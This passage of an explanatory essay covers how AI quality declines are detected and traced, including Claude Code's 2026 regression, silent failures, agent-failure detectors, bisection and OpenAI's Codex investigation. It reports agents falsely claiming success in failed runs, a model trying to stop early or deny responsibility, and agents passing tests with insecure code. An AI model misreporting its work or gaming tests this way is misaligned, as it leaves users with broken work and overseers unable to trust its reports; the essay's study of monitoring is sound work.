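These measures describe the agent's behaviour and don't directly assess the finished code. But an agent that edits a file without reading it is more likely to break something, and a user who interrupts the agent presumably saw a problem.

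According to the analysis, quality fell because the model began reasoning less around early March, when Claude Code started to hide the model's reasoning text. The share of reasoning blocks that were hidden rose from 1.5% on March 5 to 100% on March 12. Anthropic's Boris Cherny (posting as bcherny) replied that the change affected only the display. The model still reasoned, he said, but the stored transcripts no longer contained the text. He suggested that Claude may have mistaken the missing text for missing reasoning when it analysed those transcripts.

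This objection is weaker than it appears, because the analysis estimated the length of hidden reasoning instead of counting it as absent. The estimate used a signature attached to each block, which had a correlation of 0.971 with the length of the reasoning in 7,146 blocks where both were available. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether that relation held after the text disappeared. But the estimated median had already fallen from about 2,200 characters to about 720 by late February, when all the text was still visible. It was about 560 in the first days of March and about 600 after March 12. The figures are therefore evidence that reasoning really dropped in February, but not that hiding the text reduced reasoning further. The counts of reads and edits don't depend on the reasoning text.

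Cherny accepted that two other changes, adaptive thinking and the lower default effort, would have affected the amount of reasoning. Adaptive thinking took effect on February 9. By the week of February 16, the agent was reading only 2.8 files per edit, so most of the decline came before the effort default changed in early March. The caching bug of March 26 may have contributed to the later rise in interruptions, which reached 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls in the last days of the data.

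The baseline is a more serious problem. Opus 4.6 came out in early February, so some of the "good" period probably reflects an earlier model. The percentages correspond to only about 1,200 logged edits from that period, compared with about 15,000 from March 8 to 23. Most of the January logs no longer existed. Some of February's may also be missing, because the analysis lists 5,608 user prompts that month but only 1,498 requests to the model, and each prompt needs at least one request. This makes its claim that requests rose 80-fold in March unreliable.

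The engineer's work also changed. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In March he ran five to ten or more across ten projects, and 26% of the requests came from sub-agents. If one agent reads a file and another edits it, the second may appear to have edited it without reading it. Supervising ten agents at once could also lead to more interruptions, even if each agent worked as well as before.

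The engineer's script for catching Claude when it tried to stop early or deny responsibility for a fault provides only weak evidence that quality fell. The script fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, a contrast that TechRadar repeated. But he wrote it in response to those behaviours, so it couldn't have caught any that occurred before he wrote it. The analysis's counts are also inconsistent, since its breakdown of the 173 cases by type adds up to 149 and its breakdown by date adds up to 176.

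In the logs after March 8, Claude's estimated reasoning was longer between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Pacific time than in the evening and at night. The logs therefore do not support a popular belief that Claude reasoned less during US working hours.

The logs are good evidence that Claude Code behaved differently in this engineer's projects, and Anthropic's account explains part of the change. But the logs can't show how much of the change came from the new model, the new settings or the new way of working. If the engineer had saved 50 finished tasks in January, with the code as it stood before each one, he could have rerun them in March, and a change in workload wouldn't have affected the comparison.

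### Drift in production traffic

A company that operates an AI product can measure changes in its workload directly. One common measure is the population stability index, which comes from credit scoring. The operator sorts requests into categories and compares each category's share in an earlier period, $p_i$, with its share now, $q_i$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Suppose that 50% of requests used to be short questions, 30% were coding tasks and 20% were long documents, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. Then

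$$\text{PSI} = (-0.10)\ln 0.8 + 0 + (0.10)\ln 1.5 \approx 0.022 + 0.041 = 0.063.$$

By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means the mix is stable and one above 0.25 means it has changed a lot, but this rule ignores sample size. With 1,000 requests in each period, chance alone would produce a value this high in fewer than one in a million comparisons, compared with about one in five when each period has only 100 requests.

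A "stable" index also doesn't mean that the average result is stable. If the system succeeds on 90% of short questions, 80% of coding tasks and 50% of long documents, its overall success rate was

$$0.5 \times 90 + 0.3 \times 80 + 0.2 \times 50 = 79\%.$$

With the new mix, the overall success rate falls from 79% to 75%, although the system handles each kind of request as well as before. The operator can check this by weighting the new success rates by the old shares of requests. If the result is still 79%, the change in workload explains the whole decline.

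Operators can calculate the same index for outputs, for example by sorting replies by length. NinjaHawk's test of medium effort suggests that a drop in reasoning would change that index well before it changed a quality score. However, the index measures only drift, and it won't change if the shift is within a category, such as toward harder coding tasks.

### Complaints and AI graders

User complaints cover kinds of work that no panel includes, and they cost nothing to collect. Users who complained in August 2025 and again in spring 2026 were right about real faults. But the number of complaints depends on much besides quality. A product that doubles its users will get about twice as many complaints if nothing else changes. One widely shared post can prompt thousands of people to look for faults they would otherwise have ignored. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a popular explanation for the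 2023 complaints, which is that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations the longer they use it.

According to Techzine, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team acknowledged that changes in presentation also affect how users perceive the model's performance. A user who can no longer see the reasoning may trust the same answer less.

Individual reports can also contradict each other. After Cherny, posting as bcherny, suggested turning off adaptive thinking, one user replied that it made a huge difference and another that the results were just as poor. Both may be right about their own sessions, since they had different tasks and each saw only a few randomly sampled outputs. The second user also supplied session identifiers, which gave Anthropic specific sessions to investigate. Complaints are most useful when they supply tasks that a tester can run many times.

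Many tasks have no answer key, so testers often use another language model to grade the replies. The grader is also a deployed AI system, so it can drift for the same reasons. If its provider updates it to a version that penalizes long answers more, every model that writes long answers will seem to get worse.

Fronset's *What Changed This Snapshot?* (2026) reports a pattern that might come from such a change. Fronset, a company that ranks models for business tasks, found in October that at least five models from different developers scored lower than before on the same writing task. The developers are unlikely to have all made their models worse at one task at the same time, so a change in the test or its grading seems more probable. Fronset does not establish the cause.

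A tester can check for grader drift by keeping old answers and grading them again. Suppose a set of answers from September averaged 8.4 out of 10 when first graded, and the same answers average 8.1 today. The text hasn't changed, so the grader has probably become about 0.3 points stricter. If the model's new answers average 8.0, its apparent decline of 0.4 points shrinks to 0.1. This correction is only approximate, because the grader may have become stricter about some kinds of answer than others. A small set of answers graded by people shows whether the new grader is more accurate than the old one or just harsher.

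## Failures that raise no alarm

Panels and graders detect a decline only when someone runs them. The monitoring that most companies run continuously instead measures whether the server responds, how long it takes and how often it returns an error code. Bajaj gives the example of Air Canada's chatbot, which told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip. The airline had no such policy, and a Canadian tribunal held it liable. The reply was fluent, and a server would log such a request as a success.

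A conventional program often crashes when it receives bad input, but a language model will usually write a plausible reply to whatever is in its prompt. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a case from a personal-assistant system that Wu runs. A malformed character in some scraped text made a request fail, and a logging mistake put the error messages where the system kept material for a nightly digest. The model that wrote the digest turned the messages into a confident analysis of a "crisis" at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The system delivered the digest as usual, and every automated test passed.

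### Evaluation blindness

Bajaj calls the general problem "evaluation blindness". A system is failing, but every measurement its operator has installed gives a value that it could equally give if the system were healthy. In symbols, let $s$ be the state of the system, $\mathcal{M}$ the set of installed measurements and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ok}}^{M_i}$ the normal range of measurement $M_i$. Then

$$\delta(s, \mathcal{M}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M_i(s) \notin \mathcal{D}_{\text{ok}}^{M_i} \text{ for some } M_i \in \mathcal{M}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

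A failure is silent if the system's monitoring doesn't detect it. Monitoring only error rates and response times would not detect the Air Canada chatbot's incorrect reply about fares. A program that compared the chatbot's statements about fares with the airline's actual policy would have detected it.

Bajaj calls a failure like this one incidental, because nobody had installed a known check that would have revealed it. If $\mathcal{M}^*$ is the set of all measurements that the available signals allow, an incidental failure has $\delta(s, \mathcal{M}) = 0$ but $\delta(s, \mathcal{M}^*) = 1$. A structural failure has $\delta(s, \mathcal{M}^*) = 0$, so no check on those signals could reveal it. For example, if a company destroys scanned letters after an assistant summarises them, no remaining record can show that a summary omitted a deadline. To detect such omissions, the company would have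 to start keeping the letters, whereas the airline only had to use a policy document it already owned.

The boundary between structural and incidental failures depends on which checks count as available. Bajaj's main example of a structural failure is a bug in an open-source training library that corrupted training while all the usual curves looked healthy. A contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification. But anyone could have made that comparison earlier, so one could equally call the failure incidental.

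The formula also assumes that a monitor either can or can't detect a failure, but real measurements are noisy. If a failing system has a 10% chance of leaving the normal range on any given day, the alarm will take ten days on average, so the main effect of a weak monitor is to delay detection.

### The study of 50 incidents

Bajaj also collected 50 incidents and labelled each by type, severity and how people discovered it. Of these, 36 come from public sources such as court documents, regulatory filings, company postmortems and press reports. Bajaj wrote the other 14 as composites of anonymised failures at companies, to cover types with few public examples, although the abstract describes all 50 as real. The paper bases its main figure on the 36 public incidents, of which 19 (53%) were silent, meaning that no alert fired and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review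 or a complaint.

The median time to detection was two hours for infrastructure failures, three days for safety and compliance failures, and 30 days for failures of the evaluation system.

The 53% is a poor estimate of how often AI failures are silent. Faults that trigger an alert and disappear within ten minutes rarely reach a court, which pushes the figure up, but undiscovered failures are also missing, which pushes it down. Even if the 36 cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 37% to 68%. Five of the 19 silent cases are evaluation failures, which the paper defines as silent. Without them, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. The sources also include the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon software, an accounting system from 1999 that was not AI.

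Bajaj labelled all the incidents, and an engineer at Meta independently labelled 20 of them and agreed with Bajaj on every one. The engineer received only the definitions of the six failure types, so the agreement covers the type of failure but not whether it was silent. Bajaj discloses that the engineer wrote a related paper that Bajaj cites. Two other references in Bajaj's paper give the identifiers of Wu's study and of another 2026 study of silent failure but list different titles and authors, so the paper's account of earlier research needs checking.

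The study does show that silent failures are common among AI failures serious enough to enter the public record.

### Pandey's seven failure modes

In *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, the engineer Pandey (2026) describes seven ways in which agents fail in continuous use and rates whether five standard measures would catch each one. The measures are ROUGE and BERTScore, which compare a text with a reference text; accuracy, which counts correct decisions; and AgentBench and MT-Bench, which are fixed tests of agents and conversations, respectively.

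| Failure mode | Example | What would catch it, according to Pandey |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading error | An agent looks up the wrong client, then handles that client's data correctly | Accuracy and AgentBench, in part |
| Silent tool failure | A profile service times out and returns old data in a valid format | None |
| Narrowing output | A recommender offers fewer and fewer kinds of item | None |
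| Inconsistency between entry points | The same access request gets different decisions through the website and the API | MT-Bench, in part |
| Wrong explanation | A correct risk decision comes with a false reason | None |
| Shortcuts under load | The system skips data lookups to meet a time limit | Accuracy, in part |
| Pursuit of a proxy | A ranking system gains clicks while users lose trust in it | None |

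Pandey draws the examples from experience with commercial systems and gives no figures for them. The ratings are Pandey's judgement. The experiments all use artificial data and cover only four of the seven modes.

The best-known result comes from a simulation by Pandey, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 for five weeks while the diversity of the output collapsed. Bajaj cites it as empirical data, but Pandey set the accuracy figures by hand. He generated 100 outputs a week, drawn from 20 categories at first and from three at the end. Diversity is the number of categories divided by the number of outputs, so it fell from 0.200 to 0.030, a factor of 6.7 (the paper says 6.5). The simulation illustrates that accuracy and diversity can move independently, but it can't show how often they do.

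One of Pandey's remedies is to use a measure called entropy as an early warning of narrowing output. But in the simulation, entropy was higher in the fourth week, with eight categories, than in the first week, with 20 (0.973 against 0.965). The calculation seems to include only the categories still in use, so it misses the ones that have vanished. Counting categories would have triggered a warning in the third week.

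### Finding failed runs in agents' records

Several groups have tried to identify failed runs from an agent's record of messages, tool calls and results. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, labelled runs of a stock-market assistant and a research assistant. The paper reports 4,275 stock-market runs and 894 research runs, though its breakdown of the stock-market runs adds up to 4,725. The best classifier correctly classified 98% of the runs in one set and 95% in the other.

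However, many of these failures were not silent. The researchers counted a run as a failure if it used any tool or agent twice or logged an error, and a simple script can find both. The classifier missed 13 of the 438 failures in the stock-market test. Missed failures tended to be short runs that took a wrong path without a loop or an error, which are the hardest to notice in practice.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines agents that report success when they have failed. Its main dataset contains 9,876 runs by eight models on tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service. A program checks the outcome in a database, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's own report. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 (36%) ended with a false claim of success. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to argue in its written reasoning that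 the action must have worked instead of checking. In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents that recorded their own status claimed success in 75.8% of failed runs.

Companies often use another language model to judge whether a run succeeded. Advani tried five such judges with several prompts. The best had an AUC of 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. The judges tended to rate a run as successful when its closing message was confident. Giving them the full task specification did not help.

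A simple classifier based on word patterns reached an AUC of about 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. But it needs labelled examples from the same kind of work. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.70.

Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge 13%. This comparison seems unfair to the judge, because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but nearly half of the judge's. When nearly half the runs are false successes, a method that flags 10% of runs can find only about a fifth of the false successes. The AUC figures don't have this problem, and the classifier still scores higher on them.

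Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used the model's internal activations instead of its text to detect failures. They recorded the activations in successful runs and measured how far each new run departed from them. On 660 runs, the method had an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.640 for transcript length alone. But on a smaller set without any tool errors, which is closest to failure with no visible sign, the AUC fell to 0.624 (confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720). The method also requires access to the model's activations, which customers of closed models don't have.

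Even a fairly good detector raises mostly false alarms when failures are rare. If a share $\pi$ of runs fail, and the detector flags a share $r$ of the failures and a share $f$ of the good runs, then the share of its alarms that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Naagarajan and Streif set the **false-alarm rate** $f$ at 10%, and their results imply that the detector catches a share $r$ of about 63% of failed runs. If 100 of 10,000 runs fail, the detector flags 63 of them along with 990 good runs, so only 6% of its alarms are correct. If 500 fail, 25% of its alarms are correct. The researchers therefore recommend using such detectors to decide which runs people should review first.

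### How long documented regressions lasted

The published dates of several incidents make it possible to calculate how long users had worse answers before the company began a fix.

| Regression | Time until the fix | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers, 2025 | 30 days | Users |
| Wrong tokens in Claude's answers, 2025 | 3 days (Opus 4 and 4.1), 8 days (Sonnet 4) | Probably users |
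| Compiler bug in Claude's token selection, 2025 | 9 or 10 days (Haiku 3.5), 17 or 18 days (Opus 3) | Probably users |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code, 2026 | 34 days | Users |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code, 2026 | 15 days | Users |
| Word limits in Claude Code, 2026 | 4 days | Anthropic, in tests that earlier complaints had prompted |
| Old instructions in Grok's prompt, 2025 | 16 hours | Unclear |

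Two entries are marked "probably" because Anthropic describes users' complaints about Claude in general and does not say who first noticed those two bugs. Of the three 2025 bugs in Claude, only the routing error was already active when the complaints began in early August. The sources also differ by a day on some dates. For example, Willison (2025) quotes a status notice dating the end of the Haiku 3.5 problem to September 5, but Anthropic says in its later postmortem that it reversed the change on September 4.

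Most of the delay came from finding the problem. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log of the incident, first listed Opus 3 as affected on September 12, the same day the company reversed the faulty change for that model. The lower effort setting is an exception, because Anthropic had chosen it and so already knew about it. The Decoder reports that users quickly complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, but Anthropic kept the setting for more than a month.

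Grok's failure was the shortest, probably because its posts were public and outrageous. A slightly worse piece of code attracts much less attention.

Wu gives the most detailed record of detection times, covering 22 silent incidents over eight weeks in a single system. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests, but these caught almost none of the silent failures, partly because Wu counted only incidents that the tests had missed. A person reading the output caught about 70%. Wu is an unusually attentive user, so other operators might take longer to notice failures.

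### Outside checks

An operator can compare an agent's claims with evidence that the agent did not write. If an airline agent tells a customer that it has refunded $686, a program can look for the refund in the payments database. A compiler can test whether code is valid.

Such checks are easy to run, but someone has to write one for each kind of action. A benchmark specifies what the database should contain at the end. A real operator usually has no such specification, so it can confirm that a refund exists but not that the customer was entitled to it. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues of runs that a customer-service benchmark had counted as successes. Between 27% and 78% of these runs broke a required procedure, for example by skipping a policy check.

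AI-written code can also fail without raising an alarm. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,030 runs in which agents wrote or repaired security-sensitive Python code, and confirmed 170 cases in which the code was valid and passed the available tests but was insecure. In one case, the agent had to fix a program that sent outside input to the operating system as a command. It limited the input's length but left the dangerous call in place, and the program passed because the tests used only harmless input. In some systems a second agent reviewed the code, but these reviewers did not stop the confirmed failures either.

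The true number may be higher, because the researchers manually reviewed only code that a security scanner or a risk score had flagged. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so current agents may do better.

A check can also fail silently. The longest incident in Wu's study began when macOS denied a backup program access to a disk. The tools Wu used to investigate lacked permission too, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded this as normal. Finding the cause took 60 days. A check should therefore distinguish an empty result from a failure to read the data.

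### Planted tasks

An operator can mix tasks with known answers into the ordinary flow of requests. Suppose that a healthy system always solves the planted tasks and that a fault independently spoils a share $\epsilon$ of requests. The number of planted tasks needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - \epsilon)}.$$

For a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, $n$ is about 373. The operator pays for these planted requests and has to prevent them from having real effects. For example, a planted refund request should not send anyone money.

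Operators can also test their monitoring by planting faults. If an operator hides 40 known errors among real outputs and reviewers find 30 of them, the reviewers probably miss about a quarter of the real errors too, provided the real ones are equally hard to spot. Wu deliberately breaks the rule a new check should enforce and confirms that the alarm goes off. Once it didn't, and Wu discovered that 67 existing checks had been running empty code for months and reporting success every time.

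Planted tasks are limited because people write them with particular failures in mind. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the existing automated checks could not have fully prevented any of them. In 13 cases, checks added afterwards would have blocked at least part of the same problem. Planted tasks, too, are likely to be better at catching the return of an old fault than at finding a new one.

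### Human review

People can notice problems that nobody thought to test for. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 74% of the teams it surveyed rely on people to check their agents' work, and 52% use a language model as a judge. In the paper's case studies, every team that used such a judge combined it with human review. Some sent the judge's low-confidence cases to experts and also checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

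The random sample matters because a monitor's mistakes are hidden among the cases it did not flag. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends sampling these cases and weighting the results to match the real mix of work. Suppose a monitor flags 500 of 10,000 runs, and reviewers find that half of the flagged runs are bad. They also check 200 of the other 9,500 runs and find four bad ones, or 2%. The estimated number of bad runs is

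$$500 \times 0.50 + 9{,}500 \times 0.02 = 440.$$

The monitor therefore caught 250 of about 440 bad runs, or 57%. The reviewers found 254 bad runs among the 700 they read, so without the weighting they would have estimated a failure rate of 36%, when the real one is about 4.4%. The estimate of missed failures is still rough, because four bad runs in a sample of 200 are consistent with anywhere from about 50 to 480 of them.

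At five minutes per run, those 200 reviews take almost 17 hours. Reviewers also need access to the database or the finished code, because the confident closing message that misleads an AI judge can also mislead a person who sees only the transcript. Many companies do less than this. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 companies that sell AI products. Seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating their products, and 19 relied on developers to test them as a side task.

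### Tests on the live system

A company can also send test tasks through the same product, settings and servers that its customers use. The software around a model affects its results, so testing the model alone is not enough. Lu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.4 out of 100 on business tasks in Claude Code but 53.5 in Codex. Testing a different build of the same product can also mislead, and InfoQ (2026) lists the use of a different build among the reasons Anthropic missed the Claude Code faults.

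A live test can reveal that a feature isn't running. Wu wrote, tested and deployed a daily analysis job, but nobody added it to the schedule, so it never ran and never produced an error. A program that checked for the analysis each day would have detected that it was missing.

Live tests cost as much per task as ordinary use, and an agent under test may change real records unless the company gives it a separate account. That account is also the main reason live tests miss failures, because it may be on different servers from most customers, have none of their accumulated memory, or be left out of a gradual rollout. Testing from several accounts, including some with long histories, covers more of these conditions but costs more and takes longer to maintain.

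## Tracing a decline to its cause

A test can show that answers have got worse without showing which part of the system to repair. To find out, an investigator changes one part at a time and checks whether the answers recover.

### Replaying old requests

An operator can prepare for a decline by saving some requests exactly as the harness sent them, including the system prompt, tool definitions, settings and earlier conversation, along with the replies. After a decline, the operator resends each request several times and has one grader score the old and new replies together. This test bypasses the current harness because the saved requests are already assembled. If the new replies are worse, the cause is probably in the weights or the serving stack. If they are as good as the old ones, the operator can check how the harness now builds requests and handles replies, and whether people are using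 the system for different work.

The operator can also use the current harness to build a request for an old task and compare its text with the stored request. The comparison will show any missing file or added instruction before anyone runs the model.

Replay is harder with agents. Suppose a coding agent fixed a login test in March by running three commands. Given the same first request today, the model may choose a different command, and the record contains no result for it. The operator then needs a copy of the code and database from March so that the agent can redo the whole task.

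### Calling the model without the product

An investigator with no stored requests can send the same task to the product and directly to the model's API. If only the product does badly, the cause is probably in the product's prompt, settings or harness. In spring 2026, Anthropic immediately confirmed that its API was unaffected, which suggested that the cause was in Claude Code.

A good answer to a direct call does not fully rule out the model as the cause of a decline. Most direct calls are short, so they would not reveal a weakness that appears only in long conversations.

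Providers can also trace a fault by running the same code on different hardware. When Anthropic investigated the compiler bug of August 2025, its engineers wrote a small program that reproduced the wrong results on TPUs. The program gave correct results on CPUs, so the fault had to be in how the TPU ran it.

### When the model and the harness both changed

Often a new model and a new harness arrive together. If the investigator can still run the old versions, testing all four combinations separates their effects. Here is an example with invented scores:

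| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70 | 64 |
| New model | 66 | 50 |

By itself, the new model lowers the score by 4 points and the new harness lowers it by 6. If the effects simply added up, the new system would score 60. It scores 50, and the missing 10 points are the interaction:

$$I = 50 - 66 - 64 + 70 = -10.$$

An interaction like this could happen if the new harness has an instruction that the old model mostly ignored but the new model follows too literally.

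How much of the 20-point decline is due to the model depends on the order of the changes. If the model changes first, it costs 4 points and the harness then costs 16. If the harness changes first, it costs 6 and the model then costs 14. Averaging over both orders, a method that game theorists call the Shapley value, gives

$$\text{model: } \frac{-4-14}{2} = -9, \qquad \text{harness: } \frac{-6-16}{2} = -11.$$

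These figures add up to the full decline and are a fair way to divide it between the model and the harness, but they are a poor guide to how much a repair would recover. Restoring the old harness would raise the score from 50 to 66, and restoring the old model would raise it to 64, so either step alone would recover most of the loss.

If a decline requires two changes together, undoing either one removes it. *Multi-Axis Agent Bisection* (2026), a blog post about diagnosing agents, therefore makes a mistake when it says a team should suspect an interaction if its tests still fail after each recent change is undone separately. The tests would keep failing in this example only if the pass mark were above 66, which is a reason to look at scores instead of pass or fail. If undoing each change separately leaves the score as low as before, a likelier explanation is that either change is enough to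 cause the whole decline, so the team has to undo both.

Interactions are also hard to measure. $I$ combines four scores, so its standard error is twice that of a single score. With a standard error of 2.5 points per score, as in the Qwen Code study, an interaction of −10 would be only two standard errors from zero.

Real interactions can be larger than the one in the example. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right in a simple loop that alternates between reasoning and acting, and 84% in a harness that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. The same switch raised GPT-5.5's score by less than 2 points.

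The 28-point gain excludes runs affected by a software error in handling replies from Anthropic's API. Counting those runs as failures halves the gain. The two harnesses also had somewhat different tools, so the reviewer may not account for all of the gain. But the harness's effect differed clearly between models, however Starace treated the affected runs.

Other evidence suggests that the harness has a smaller effect. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 coding tasks. Each model's success rate differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, although the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models, which fits poorly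 with these results. An investigator therefore has to test the model and harness in use rather than assume either view.

The number of combinations to test doubles with every layer that has changed. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five agent components, such as planning, memory and retrieval, and found that some interfere with each other. A team handling an incident will rarely have time for 32 evaluations. It can instead hold one layer fixed, as Ben Sghaier and colleagues did with the model in the Qwen Code study, and search the history of another.

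### Searching the history by halves

Suppose release 100 of a harness worked well, release 164 does not, and nobody knows which of the 64 releases after release 100 caused the decline. The investigator tests release 132. If it is bad, the cause is one of releases 101 to 132; otherwise, it is one of releases 133 to 164. Each test halves the range, so six tests are enough to find the release. Programmers call this bisection, and the version-control program Git has a command for it.

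Bisection works best when a test always gives the right answer, as when a program either crashes or doesn't. Quality scores are noisy. If each test has a 95% chance of classifying a release correctly, the chance that all six do is

$$0.95^6 \approx 0.74,$$

so about one search in four goes wrong. For a 95% chance of finding the right release, each test has to be right about 99% of the time, which takes many more runs. It is also worth testing the suspected release and the one before it again with a larger set of tasks.

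Bisection also assumes that quality fell once and stayed down, which wasn't true of Claude Code in spring 2026. Suppose an investigator with very sensitive tests knew that Claude Code was good on March 1 and bad on April 18. Bisection would have started with the March 25 version, found it worse because of the lower default effort, and traced the decline to the March 4 change. But by April 18, Anthropic had already reversed that change for at least some users, and the word limits were making their answers worse. The investigator would have found a real fault, but not the one still affecting those users. They could have caught the mistake by undoing the suspected change in the current version and checking whether quality recovered.

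A customer can bisect only part of the system, because they can install an old version of the harness but can't restore last month's serving stack.

### OpenAI's investigation of Codex

Complaints about OpenAI's Codex increased around September 15, 2025, when the company released GPT-5-Codex, a new model for it. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes the investigation that followed. Neither the staff's own use nor the main product figures showed a problem, but the team did not understand the complaints and assigned some of its best engineers to them full time. The launch had changed both the model and its deployment, since OpenAI's changelog for that day lists the new model and automatic compaction in Codex's command-line program.

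The team announced a plan on October 24 and published its findings a week later. It began by removing differences between users. All OpenAI employees switched to the set-up that customers had, and engineers removed more than 60 feature flags and started on 80 more. They also improved Codex's feedback command, so that they could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. They were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. A separate group spent the working week proposing possible causes and testing them one by one:

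| Possible cause | What OpenAI examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in hardware | Evaluations on each type of hardware, and data on which users kept coming back | Slightly worse performance on some older hardware |
| Compaction | Evaluations of sessions with repeated compaction | Performance fell as the number of compactions rose |
| Token selection | The code that restricts which tokens the model may produce | A bug that made some answers switch language in mid-sentence |
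| File editing | Sessions that users reported | After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again |
| Slow tasks | Response times and reported sessions | No general slowdown, but the model sometimes retried a task with ever longer time limits |
| Request handling | More than 100 code changes, and the tokens sent to the model over several months | Two extra line breaks, with no effect on performance |
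| Codex releases from 0.40 on | Evaluations of every release | No regression, and about 10% fewer tokens from 0.45 |
| Prompt changes over two months | Evaluations | No regression |
| Web search | Evaluations | No regression |

OpenAI retired the older hardware. Data on returning users alone would have been weak evidence that the hardware was at fault, since people stop using a product for many reasons, but direct evaluations supported the same conclusion. The token-selection bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

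Compaction probably affected more people, because a growing share of sessions used it. OpenAI changed Codex to stop it from summarizing earlier summaries, and added a warning that long conversations and repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

At least one of the faults was in the model, so the complaints had causes in both the model and its deployment. OpenAI planned to stop the file deletions by improving future models, and its changelog records a November 6 update to GPT-5-Codex that made file edits more reliable and destructive actions rarer.

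OpenAI attributed them to a combination of smaller faults and gradual changes in behaviour, rather than to a single large fault. New features such as compaction had encouraged some of these changes. Users had also connected more outside tools to Codex over time, although the number of turns and tokens per session had stayed fairly steady.

This conclusion is plausible, and the range of tests behind it is impressive. But OpenAI gives a size for only one fault, the token-selection bug, and publishes no evaluation scores, so readers can't tell whether the faults it found were together large enough to account for the complaints.

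### The bug that the investigation missed

Codex had another fault during that investigation. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, the developer who reported it, traces it to version 0.43.0, released on October 1, 2025. From that version on, a security routine deleted environment variables that tell programs where to find shared libraries. It did this each time Codex started, so every command Codex ran lacked those settings. On some computers, numerical programs could no longer find their fast libraries and used slow ones instead, without an error message. A calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.71 seconds, about 11 times as long. Fitch also reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for work on graphics chips, but does not give the timings.

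Fitch reported the bug on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI fixed it the next day. In its release notes for version 0.80.0, OpenAI confirmed more than tenfold slowdowns in programs that needed the deleted variables, especially those that use graphics chips. In the note accompanying the fix, OpenAI explained that developers had added the routine as a precaution, not in response to a known security problem.

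Several things made the bug hard to see. It affected only people whose software depended on those variables. The routine did not run in the debug builds that engineers use to look for faults, and OpenAI's *codex-process-hardening* (2025) lists blocking debuggers among its functions. The same routine also could not handle variables with unusual characters. OpenAI's *fix* for that problem in December 2025 left the deletion in place.

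The bug slowed the commands the agent ran but did not directly change the model's replies. A slow command might time out, and the agent could then retry it or give up, so the user would see worse work. Neither Fitch nor OpenAI reports how often this happened. The bug can't have caused the first complaints, which began about two weeks before it existed. Fitch writes that OpenAI's team investigated for weeks without finding this cause, but OpenAI describes about a week of work on a broader problem.

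OpenAI had evaluated every release from 0.40 onward, so its tests must have included affected releases, yet they showed no regression. Most likely, the test computers did not need the deleted variables.

How much a negative result means depends on the test's chance of detecting the fault. Let $\pi$ be the probability of a fault before the test and $d$ the probability that the test would detect it. If the test never raises a false alarm, the probability of a fault after a negative result is

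$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{negative}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}.$$

If an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance of a fault, a negative result from a test with an 80% chance of detecting it lowers that probability to 17%. A negative result from a test with a 5% chance of detecting it lowers the probability only to 49%. OpenAI's evaluations were probably like the first test for ordinary coding tasks, and like the second for work that depends on an unusual library set-up.

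The later bug shows that the list of smaller faults was incomplete, but it does not refute OpenAI's conclusion that no single large fault explained the complaints. That conclusion would have been more useful if OpenAI had stated which computers and kinds of work the tests covered.

### What users, operators and providers can test

Users can test for some causes themselves. If an agent does badly in a long session, the user can restore the files and give it the same task in a new session. If it does better, that suggests the accumulated conversation was the cause. The user can then disconnect outside tools, set the effort level by hand or install an earlier release, one change at a time, testing each more than once. OpenAI recommends simple set-ups and short conversations for the best results.

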